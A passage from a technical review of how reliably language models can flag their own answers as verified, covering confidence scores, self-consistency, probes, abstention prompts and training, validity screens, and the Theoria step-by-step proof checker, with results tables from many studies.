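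The models rated all four options for each question, so they would not have chosen many of the answers presented as their own. Only one option could be right, but the models' average confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When the answers appeared in the user's message, the total was between 135% and 243%.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the answer into the user's message before asking the model about it. This improved calibration, but they did not measure its effect on selective risk. The model's confidence in some wrong answers rose from near zero to as much as 60% when they were presented as its own, so moving the answer may also improve the ranking of answers by confidence.

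Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested whether self-verification is worth the extra computation. The experiment used five small open-weight models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. Each model scored every option by its likelihood, and the highest-scoring option became the answer. The same model then judged the answer chosen by averaged likelihood, using P(True). These are the results for Qwen-7B, the model with the largest gain:

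| Questions | Signal | AUROC | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Averaged likelihood | 0.555 | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-verification | 0.886 | 46.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | Summed likelihood | 0.753 | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Averaged likelihood | 0.593 | 0.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Self-verification | 0.667 | 0.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Summed likelihood | 0.742 | 11.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification raised coverage at 10% error to 46.3%, from 0.9% with averaged likelihood. Much of this gain is due to the weakness of averaged likelihood, since summed likelihood reached 33.4% without a second prompt. On TruthfulQA, self-verification had a better AUROC than averaged likelihood but still verified almost nothing at 10% error, while summed likelihood verified 11.8%. Summed likelihood can choose a different option from averaged likelihood, so its advantage may come partly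 from better answers and partly from ranking them better.

Results for the other models were weaker. Qwen-1.5B reached 9.6% coverage at 10% error on ARC-Challenge with self-verification and 9.4% with summed likelihood. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC for self-verification fell from 0.62 to 0.55 when Phalod reworded the prompt, and TinyLlama's was 0.36. Phalod suggests that a model may detect an error in its reasoning but not a false belief, because the same belief affects both the answer and the check. The experiment doesn't establish this, since the two sets of questions differ in many other ways.

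### When every sample is wrong

False beliefs also make self-consistency less reliable. In Ding's data, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the GPQA results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement results. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, the majority answer was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement results. In a smaller check with ten samples per question, the figure was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ding notes that some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

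*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured repeated errors on FinQA, a set of questions that financial analysts wrote about company filings. A model has to find the right figures in a document and calculate something from them, such as a growth rate. Three models each answered about 6,100 questions. Wang called an answer "confident" only if eight further samples all agreed with it.

| Model | Confident answers, share of all answers | Confident and wrong, share of all answers | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
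|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 14% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 5% | 15% |

The figures of 19%, 14% and 5% are shares of all answers, including those that were not confident. The last column shows the selective risk of a flag based on unanimous agreement. For Qwen3-8B, such a flag would have 82% coverage and only 77% precision. Eight out of eight is already the highest possible threshold. About 62% of Qwen3-8B's errors were unanimous, compared with 13% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

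In 38% to 53% of the confident errors, depending on the model, the written reasoning contained all the right figures but the result was wrong, for example because the model applied the wrong operation. In another 27% to 38%, the model missed at least one figure it needed, for example because it read the wrong year. Wang graded the answers automatically and estimates that 4% to 6% of the grades were wrong, so some of the confident errors may have been correct answers.

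Larger models may not solve this problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that as models grow, errors that vary from sample to sample become rarer, while errors that repeat stay as common or become more so. The repeated errors often differ between models, so a second model may catch some of them. But different models' errors are not independent. Ding gave 46 GPQA questions to both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both were wrong on 14, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Ding estimates that chance would produce about five such matches.

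### Which signals hold up at low error rates?

None of these signals alone reliably brings the error rate close to zero. The most promising approach combines agreement among samples with a probe, because a probe can still help separate right answers from wrong ones when the model gives the same answer in every sample.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) combined semantic entropy with a probe that predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. They tested the combination on four small models, using trivia and medical questions. Many of Qwen3-4B's trivia answers, including some wrong ones, tied at a semantic entropy of zero, the best possible score. The probe gave these answers a range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. Semantic entropy had the better AUROC for Llama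 3.2 3B (0.884 against 0.813), while the probe was better for Qwen3-4B (0.888 against 0.844).

Phillips and colleagues fed both scores into a logistic regression. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the methods based on entropy brought the error rate below 15% only at very low coverage. Adding the probe made lower error rates possible. When the researchers set a threshold to meet a target error rate on one group of questions and applied it to another, the actual error rate was well above the strictest targets with entropy alone and closer to them with the probe added. On MedicalQA, the hardest set, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help meet the targets. All the targets were between 5% and 30%, so the experiment does not show whether the combination would work at 1%.

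Wang's results also support using a probe as a second filter. Among the unanimous FinQA answers, a probe had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best signal from the model's output (either likelihood or P(True)). For Qwen3-8B, rejecting the 30% of unanimous answers that the probe scored as most likely to be wrong would remove about 60% of the errors. That would raise precision from 77% to about 86% and reduce coverage from 82% to 57%.

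Probes also have limits. When Wang trained a probe on FinQA and tested it on another set of financial questions, or the reverse, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16. In a pilot test, a probe trained on the activations of a model with random weights reached an AUROC of 0.625, so probes partly detect surface features of the text. A probe that read the activations before the model began its answer reached 0.70 to 0.73 among the unanimous FinQA answers, which suggests that much of the signal comes from the question rather than the particular answer.

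Comparing probes with uncalibrated scores can also exaggerate the probes' benefit. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, measured how useful a confidence score is for deciding which answers to trust, on a scale where a perfect score earns 1. On MMLU, averaged over six models, the best probe and the model's raw probability were almost equal when the threshold was below one third (0.91 and 0.90). When it was above two thirds, the probe scored 0.80 and the raw probability 0.54. Recalibrating the raw probability, which matters when the consequences of errors determine the threshold, raised its score to 0.74. On summaries of scientific papers, the probe gave no advantage at these strict thresholds.

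Where activations are unavailable, several cheap signals together may still do better than one. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answer 100 school mathematics problems four times each. The most common answer was right on 62 of them. A logistic regression then estimated which of these majority answers were right, using seven signals:

- the share of samples that gave the majority answer
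- the entropy of the sampled answers
- the number of different answers
- whether the majority agreed with the answer the model gave without random sampling
- whether it agreed with the answer a verifier had picked
- the average length of the samples
- how much their length varied

Of the 50 answers with the highest estimates, 47 were right, which is 94% precision at 50% coverage. Only 6 of the next 25 were right, and 9 of the last 25, so the ranking was useful at the top but not in the lower half. With only 50 verified answers, the 95% interval for precision runs from 84% to 98%. That interval may be too optimistic, because Kaliaperumal designed the analysis after the results were known. The regression never scored a question it had been fitted to, but fitting and testing both used the same 100 problems. Kaliaperumal calls the result exploratory until new data confirm it.

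## Can a model be told or trained to set the flag itself?

Usually a program outside the model sets the flag by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. The model could instead make this decision, either by saying "I don't know" when it is unsure or by withdrawing an answer it has already given. Most experiments use the first method, so every answer the model gives counts as verified, and coverage is the share of questions it answers.

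### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess never scores worse than declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of a stranger's birthday. A random date is right about one time in 365, so guessing earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for declining.

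Developers use these scores to choose between models, and a model that guesses more can score higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got slightly more questions right than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

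The remedy in the 2025 paper is to state a confidence target *t* in the question and deduct points for errors. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. By Chow's rule, answering then scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right earns half a point on average, one with a 90% chance earns nothing, and one with an 80% chance loses a point. A target of 0 gives ordinary marking, where a wrong answer loses no points.

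The prompt has to state the penalty for a wrong answer. Otherwise a model has no basis for setting its level of caution, since no single level suits every test. With the penalty stated, one model could do best at every confidence target *t* by declining to answer whenever its chance of being right is below *t*. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration". An examiner can test for it by comparing accuracy at different targets, without asking the model for a confidence score.

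### Telling the model what an error costs

Current models respond to a stated target but don't meet it. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with targets of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. All four models abstained more as the target rose. But at 75% and 90% they all scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. A negative score also means that precision was below the target, because answers that are right exactly as often as the target requires score zero on average.

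In a simple consistency check, the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. With no penalty for errors, it chose the better answer instead of abstaining. When the prompt stated how errors would count, the check raised these scores for every model at every penalty. Under ordinary marking with no stated rule, the check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer aiming for accuracy would have a reason to leave it out.

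Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models hardly responded to penalties for wrong answers. The prompts set penalties of up to 100 points for an error, and at 100 points answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is at least 99%. The models still answered nearly every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, with penalties of 10 or more, only 12% to 62% of decisions to answer or abstain, depending on the model, were the best choice given the model's own stated confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made little difference.

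Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold externally to the models' stated confidence. This improved the scores of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09, for example. But all ten models still scored below 0, which is what they would have scored by declining every question. An external threshold can make a system decline more often, but it can't correct a model that states high confidence in wrong answers.

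In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a more elaborate prompt. They asked the model for a confidence score, told it that it would get +1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and added five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 70%. They tested the prompt on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. After each abstention, they asked for the model's best guess to count the right answers it had withheld. They also compared the prompt with a threshold on stated confidence, set to give the same coverage.

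| Model | Precision with a plain question | Coverage with I-CALM | Precision with I-CALM | Precision with a threshold at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 46.7% | 56.4% | 64.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.6% | 70.6% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.7% | 44.7% | 48.5% | 42.9% |

The prompt raised precision by 12 to 18 percentage points over a plain question. No model reached 70% precision, although under the payoffs each answer should have at least a 70% chance of being correct. The prompt was clearly better than the threshold only for Llama, and it was worse for GPT-5 mini. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% over thresholding, measured by recall minus the false acceptance rate. Llama gained 78% and Gemini 16%, while GPT-5 mini lost 8%.

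A shorter instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain had unpredictable effects. Coverage was 70% for Gemini, 29% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama.

The size of the announced payoffs mattered less than it should have. In a test with GPT-5 mini, raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 left the share of wrong answers at about 42%, although with the higher penalty the model should answer only when it is more than 99.4% confident. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 reduced the share of wrong answers to 28.5%. The model should never answer when the reward is that high, but it still gave more than two thirds of the right answers it could have given. A reward for abstaining therefore seems to influence models more than a penalty for errors, though Kalai and colleagues found similar results with either wording in a small test.

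A model's abstentions can still depend on its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence from its calibrated output probabilities. The model abstained more often when this confidence was low, and about half the time when it was 77%. The prompt stated no threshold, but GPT-4o behaved as if it had one of its own. The penalty experiments suggest that such built-in thresholds are hard to change by prompting.

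### Training a model to decline

Training can reward a model for declining to answer at the right times. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained models with a penalty for wrong answers and needed a separate model for each penalty. Earlier attempts to train one model to follow any target stated in the prompt had failed.

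*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to how GRPO, a common training algorithm, scales rewards. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a group of responses from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers and four abstentions to the same question. With a target of 50%, each wrong answer scores −1 and each abstention scores 0. With a target of 90%, the scores are −9 and 0. After scaling, both cases become −1 for each wrong answer and +1 for each abstention, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It affects the result only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

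Without the division, the adjusted rewards are −0.5 and +0.5 at the 50% target, and −4.5 and +4.5 at the 90% target. The large penalties can dominate training and make it unstable, so He and colleagues scale down all the rewards at high targets, more strongly as training proceeds. Scaling the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same factor doesn't change the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile.

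A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was the first single model trained to follow a precision target given in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its precision rose from about 68% to 81%, well short of 90%. If these averages came from one set of 100 questions, the model would have answered 81 at the lowest target, 55 of them correctly, and 51 at the highest, 41 of them correctly. It would have given up about 14 right answers to avoid about 16 wrong ones, so the added abstentions were not very selective.

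Training can also get stuck on one behaviour. If a model abstains in every response to a question, all the responses get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse mathematically. The fix it proposes is similar to a method that rewards a model for answering correctly and reporting its confidence accurately, and leaves the decision to abstain for later.

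Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, took a different approach and trained models to check their answers before giving them. They built training examples from trivia questions in five steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A stronger model writes a related question that tests this answer, for example by rephrasing the original.
3. The model answers the related question without seeing its first answer.
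4. The model answers the original question again, this time with the related question and its answer in view.
5. A judge model decides whether the two answers to the original question are consistent. If so, the example ends with the answer. Otherwise it ends with an abstention.

After training, the model writes the whole check itself. Some training examples contain false answers, which the model could learn as facts. The researchers therefore kept the false passages in the text but excluded them from the training objective, so the model learned to respond to errors without learning to produce them.

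They compared this method, called VeriFY, with self-consistency and with *knowledge probing*, which trains a model to decline questions it previously got wrong. These are the results on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions:

| Model | Method | Coverage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Knowledge probing | 71.2% | 90.3% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Self-consistency | 85.3% | 86.7% | 94.3% |
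| Gemma 2 9B | VeriFY | 84.7% | 88.2% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge probing | 79.7% | 88.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-consistency | 60.5% | 96.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | VeriFY | 85.5% | 88.7% | 93.5% |

For Gemma, VeriFY was 1.5 points more precise than self-consistency at almost the same coverage. On other sets of questions, the same trained model's precision was much lower, at 62% on NQ-Open, 56% on FreshQA and 54% on HotpotQA, only 6 to 10 points above the original model's. The training examples didn't transfer well between model families either. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on examples generated by a Qwen model, it declined only 1.5% of the questions.

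The Llama results are harder to judge because VeriFY answered far more questions than self-consistency but was far less precise. VeriFY scored higher on the paper's summary measure, which combines precision and recall, by 91.0 to 83.2, but someone who needs 95% precision would still choose self-consistency.

### Is training better than a threshold?

A fair comparison of two systems requires them to answer the same share of questions. Suppose one model answers 80 questions out of 100 and gets 72 right, while another answers 40 and gets 38 right. The second has higher precision, 95% against 90%, but the first might also get 38 right if it answered only the 40 questions it was most confident about. Counting errors over all the questions doesn't solve the problem, because a system can reduce that count by withholding answers at random.

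Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They measured the coverage of each model trained to abstain, then set a threshold on a confidence score to match it. They tested three training methods. R-Tuning teaches a model from examples that include "I don't know". TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. UCPO is a variant that adjusts the rewards during training. The table shows the share of answers that were wrong, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions. Both threshold columns use a probe as the confidence score.

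| Training method | Model trained to abstain | Original model with a threshold | Model trained for accuracy, with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A threshold on the original model beat R-Tuning and UCPO but lost to TruthRL. Zhang and colleagues explain TruthRL's advantage by separating two effects of training, which can improve a model's choice of questions to decline and can also correct some of its answers. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions wrong, and a method declines 40 questions, including 30 of those 50. Then 20 of the remaining 60 answers are wrong, a selective risk of 33%. If training also corrects 5 of these 20, the risk falls to 25%, even though the method is no better at choosing which questions to decline.

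TruthRL was no better than a threshold on semantic entropy at choosing which questions to decline. On average, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for the threshold. The difference in risk came from TruthRL's better answers.

The researchers therefore trained models only to answer correctly, with no reward for abstaining, and applied a threshold afterwards. With a probe, this approach had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its average advantage was 1.5 percentage points. That average comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, where the advantage was 5 points; on the other two models the approach was 0.3 points worse. For those two, the main benefit is control over coverage, because the threshold can be moved after training. When the researchers retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, its coverage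 varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set.

Most of these error rates are too high for a strict flag. The lowest was 2.1%, for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA at 46% coverage, with training for accuracy and a threshold on semantic entropy. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

### Checking whether a model's own flag means anything

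A model can also answer first and then mark the answer as one to keep or withdraw. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) proposes a test of whether such yes/no signals carry any information. A signal is invalid if the model keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers, withdraws at least half of its right ones, or withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones. A signal is valid only if the model keeps right answers measurably more often than wrong ones. Each verdict requires enough data to rule out chance, and the remaining cases are indeterminate.

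Cacioli screened 20 models on 452 questions with two possible answers each. Fifteen models were valid, four were indeterminate and one, DeepSeek-R1, was invalid. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers. The 24 answers it kept were all correct, but flagging only those answers would have given just 5% coverage.

These results, from November 2026, correct an earlier version. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, a companion paper, had reported that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to 11% where it was most confident, and that reversing its scores would have separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. Both findings came from a software error that recorded DeepSeek-R1's 71 refusals to answer as confident wrong answers, and Cacioli has withdrawn them. In the corrected data, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy stays near 98% at every level of coverage.

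Of the four indeterminate models, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking kept 26 of 27. Both made too few errors for the screen to classify them as invalid, which takes at least 35 errors even if a model keeps every wrong answer. Half of the 20 models made fewer than 35. For the other two indeterminate models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano, the screen showed no measurable link between keeping an answer and its being right.

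The models that passed the screen still kept between 40% and 90% of their wrong answers, so passing it does not make a flag precise. GLM-5's decisions correlated most strongly with correctness, yet it kept 16 of its 20 errors. Using its decisions as a flag would have raised precision only from 95.6% to 96.4%.

A model that passes on one task may fail on another. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected confidence scores from 0 to 100 on MMLU and treated scores of 90 or more as "keep". Four Gemma 3 models were invalid on MMLU, including three that had been valid on the two-answer questions. Conversely, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking had AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.77 on MMLU. Across the 20 models in both tests, performance on one did not predict performance on the other. The tests differed in their questions and in how they elicited confidence, so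 either difference could be responsible.

The result also depends on the cut-off. When Cacioli counted scores of 50 or more as "keep", 24 of the 33 models tested on MMLU were invalid, because most of them rarely gave a score below 50. A developer therefore has to screen a model with the same kind of questions, prompt and cut-off that the finished system will use.

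## Does checking every reasoning step make the flag reliable?

Confidence scores and trained abstention judge an answer as a whole. Saldivar and Slivinski's system, Theoria, instead checks the reasoning behind the answer one step at a time and flags the answer as verified only if every step passes. Because its judges are language models, it can handle questions in ordinary language that would be hard to translate for a formal proof checker.

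### Rewriting the reasoning

A language model, the *solver*, answers the question and explains its reasoning. Another model, the *formalizer*, rewrites the explanation as a series of states. A state is a list of what the argument has established so far, and its first line holds the answer, which starts as "ANSWER = ?". Each step changes the state and gives one of three types of justification:

- A *citation* names a theorem, definition, law or rule of inference.
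- A *computation* is arithmetic, algebra or another mechanical procedure.
- A *problem-given* justification points to a fact that the question states outright. A consequence of that fact needs a step of its own.

Suppose the question is how many real numbers *x* satisfy *x*² = 3*x*. The solver replies that dividing by *x* gives *x* = 3, so there is one. The formalizer might write:

| State | Contents | Justification for the change |
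|---|---|---|
| 0 | ANSWER = ?; *x*² = 3*x* | Starting point, from the question |
| 1 | ANSWER = ?; *x* = 3 | Computation: divide both sides by *x* |
| 2 | ANSWER = 1 | Computation: count the solutions |

A justification has to account for every change between two states. Write Δ(*S*ᵢ₋₁, *S*ᵢ) for the changes that step *i* makes, and *L*(*e*ᵢ) for the changes that its justification *e*ᵢ allows, given the question and the previous state. The step is acceptable if

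Δ(*S*ᵢ₋₁, *S*ᵢ) ⊆ *L*(*e*ᵢ)

Here, the first step divides by *x* to replace *x*² = 3*x* with *x* = 3. This is valid only if *x* is not zero, and state 0 does not include that condition. The condition is a *hidden premise*, an unstated assumption that the argument needs. The formalizer could add "*x* ≠ 0" in a separate step, but nothing in the question, and no theorem or calculation, supports it. Either way, the rewritten proof contains an unlicensed change, one that its justification does not allow, and a judge should reject it. An acceptable step would replace *x*² = 3*x* with "*x* = 0 or *x* = 3", which leads to the correct answer, two.

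Saldivar and Slivinski prove that a hidden premise always shows up in this way if the states record every difference. In practice, a language model has to write complete states and another has to notice the unlicensed change. The chance of missing an error therefore has two parts:

P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses it | exposed)

If the rewriting failed to expose 5% of errors and the judges missed 10% of the exposed ones, 14.5% of errors would go undetected. Rewriting may also fail to expose a misreading of the question. If state 0 has "at least" where the question has "at most", every later step can be correct and the answer still wrong. A separate judge compares state 0 with the question, but it can miss a subtle misreading.

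### From step checks to a yes/no flag

Theoria sends each step to a judge that handles its type of justification. The computation judge redoes the calculation, the citation judge checks that the cited result exists and applies, and the problem-given judge looks for the fact in the question. The judges' prompts include a warning that language models fabricate things and an instruction to look for errors.

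*Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage* points out that one fatal flaw is enough to reject a proof, but accepting it requires every part to hold. The longer a sound proof is, the more likely it is to be wrongly rejected. If judges reject 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, a sound proof with 16 steps passes 72% of the time. If they reject 5%, it passes only 44% of the time.

Theoria has several ways to recover sound proofs. One is a *pedantry filter*, which reviews each rejection and can overrule it only if every objection concerns presentation, not substance. Gupta and colleagues, who later tested Theoria with smaller models, give an example from a 16-step proof that there are infinitely many primes. At step 2, the formalizer shortened the label "Assumption H (for contradiction)" to "Assumption H". A judge rejected the change, but the filter overruled the judge.

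If the rejection stands, a *convention lift* can add to the proof's listed premises a standard assumption that specialists would take for granted, such as units in which the speed of light is 1. If the rejection still stands, the formalizer can correct the proof or ask the solver for a new answer, up to a fixed number of attempts. If a proof passes, the system flags the answer "yes". Otherwise, it withholds the answer. These allowances raise coverage, but each also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass.

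### Results on expert questions

Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, whose original answer key contains many errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics reasoning, examined 99 of the exam's questions and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Theoria's test used the cleanest questions from *HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic review of the exam. Of 200 text-only questions, content filters blocked six and software crashes stopped nine, which left 185.

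The solver could search the web and got 155 of the 185 right on its own (83.8%). Theoria verified 105 answers (56.8% coverage), and 96 of these matched the answer key (91.4% precision). Saldivar and Slivinski argue that the other nine are also defensible. A separate grading of the solver's answers shows how well Theoria selected among them:

| | Solver right | Solver wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
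| Verified | 97 | 8 | 105 |
| Declined | 58 | 22 | 80 |
| Total | 155 | 30 | 185 |

By this count, Theoria verified 63% of the right answers and 27% of the wrong ones, so verification multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 2.3. Much of its 91.4% precision therefore came from the solver's accuracy. To reach 99% precision with the same recall, Theoria could verify only about 3% of the wrong answers, or one in 30 instead of eight in 30.

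Theoria did better on GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, where 33 of its 34 verified answers were right (97.1%). The solver was also more accurate there before verification, answering 59 of 65 questions correctly. With only 34 verified answers, the 95% interval for precision is 85% to 99.5%.

### Comparison with a single judge

A much simpler check performed as well. Saldivar and Slivinski asked Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 to score each answer as a whole from 0 to 1, then accepted the 105 answers each model scored highest. They also told Opus to verify an answer only if it was highly confident, and let it decide how many to verify. The table shows these results and the results of requiring several checks to agree.

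| Check | Verified | Coverage | Right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoria | 105 | 56.8% | 96 | 91.4% |
| Opus score | 105 | 56.8% | 97 | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 score | 105 | 56.8% | 98 | 93.3% |
| Opus, free to abstain | 148 | 80.0% | 134 | 90.5% |
| At least two of Theoria and the two scores | 109 | 58.9% | 102 | 93.6% |
| Theoria and Opus score | 77 | 41.6% | 74 | 96.1% |
| Theoria and GPT-5.5 score | 86 | 46.5% | 82 | 95.3% |
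| Theoria and both scores | 67 | 36.2% | 65 | 97.0% |

The differences between Theoria and the two scores could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, checking every step gives people a record they can inspect, but the answers it verifies are no more accurate than those selected by a single confidence score.

Saldivar and Slivinski stress that Opus, when free to abstain, verified 14 wrong answers, compared with Theoria's nine. But Opus also verified more answers overall, 148 to Theoria's 105, and 38 of the 43 extra answers (88%) were right, so the extra errors mostly reflect its higher coverage.

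The paper's main argument for Theoria is that it fails on different questions from the models that score whole answers. Theoria and the Opus score shared only two errors, out of 14 questions on which at least one of them passed a wrong answer. That is about the overlap expected if each had passed eight of the solver's 30 wrong answers at random. Theoria and GPT-5.5 shared four errors out of 11, but so did Opus and GPT-5.5, which both scored whole answers. Theoria's errors therefore overlapped with GPT-5.5's as much as Opus's did, and it is unclear how much the step-by-step format contributed. The counts are also slightly uncertain, because the overlap analysis lists eight errors for Theoria and the main results list nine, with only six questions on both lists.

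Requiring all three checks to agree gave the highest precision, 97.0%, although with 67 answers the 95% interval runs from about 90% to 99%. The paper does not report how the two whole-answer scores perform together without Theoria, but its other counts imply that they agreed on about 80 answers, four of them wrong, which is 95% precision at 43% coverage. Pairing either score with Theoria gave similar results, so most of the gain seems to come from requiring any two checks to agree.

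The paper also describes an "oracle" combination with 100% precision. It takes all the answers that either of two checks verified and picks the best 105. For Theoria and Opus, the combined list has 133 answers, of which 119 are right, so someone with the answer key can pick 105 right ones. A system in use has no answer key and can't make this selection. An oracle could also pick 105 right answers without any checks, since the solver got 155 right, so the 100% figure doesn't measure how well the checks work. Saldivar and Slivinski take it to mean that the two checks in a pair never both pass a wrong answer on the same question, but their error table lists two questions on which all three checks did.

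### Planted errors

Theoria's format did show a clear advantage in a test with planted errors. Saldivar and Slivinski generated 95 proofs in 15 subjects, each with one deliberate mistake. GPT-5.5 with web search checked them both step by step in Theoria's format and by reading the whole proof at once.

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught by step checking | Caught by whole-proof reading |
|---|---|---|---|
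| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 95 | 90 (94.7%) | 79 (83.2%) |

Step checking caught 12 errors that whole-proof reading missed, and the reverse happened once. Step checking did better only on hidden premises and fabricated citations, as the theory had predicted. It had no advantage on wrong sums, which are just as visible in ordinary prose, or on misapplied theorems, because deciding whether a theorem applies takes the same judgment in either format.

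Since both methods used the same model, the format probably explains the difference. However, catching more planted errors did not lead to higher precision on real questions. Step checking missed about 5% of the planted errors, whereas Theoria verified 27% of the solver's wrong answers on the expert questions. A planted error is in one identifiable step, while a real error may begin with a misreading that affects the whole argument. The solver's errors had also remained after a web search, so they may have been harder to spot. The share of planted errors caught also doesn't measure how often a method rejects sound proofs, which determines coverage.

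### Results with smaller models

Gupta and colleagues ran Theoria on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their best setup used Qwen3-14B as solver and judges, and gpt-oss-20b as formalizer. The table compares the accuracy of the solver's first answers with the precision of the verified answers, pooled over three or four runs.

| Questions | Models | First answers right | Coverage | Precision |
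|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% |
| GPQA | Qwen3-14B only | 60.5% | 30.5% | 75.4% |
| GPQA | Qwen3-32B only | 58.7% | 45.3% | 72.8% |
| GPQA | Phi-4 only | 44.3% | 8.0% | 75.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% |

Precision rose most where the solver was often wrong. On the AIME mathematics competition, the 94.7% precision comes from only 19 verified answers, so its 95% interval runs from 78% to 100%. Checking added little on the easier problems from MATH-500. In 300 attempts, it reduced errors from about ten to four, but also reduced right answers from about 290 to 256.

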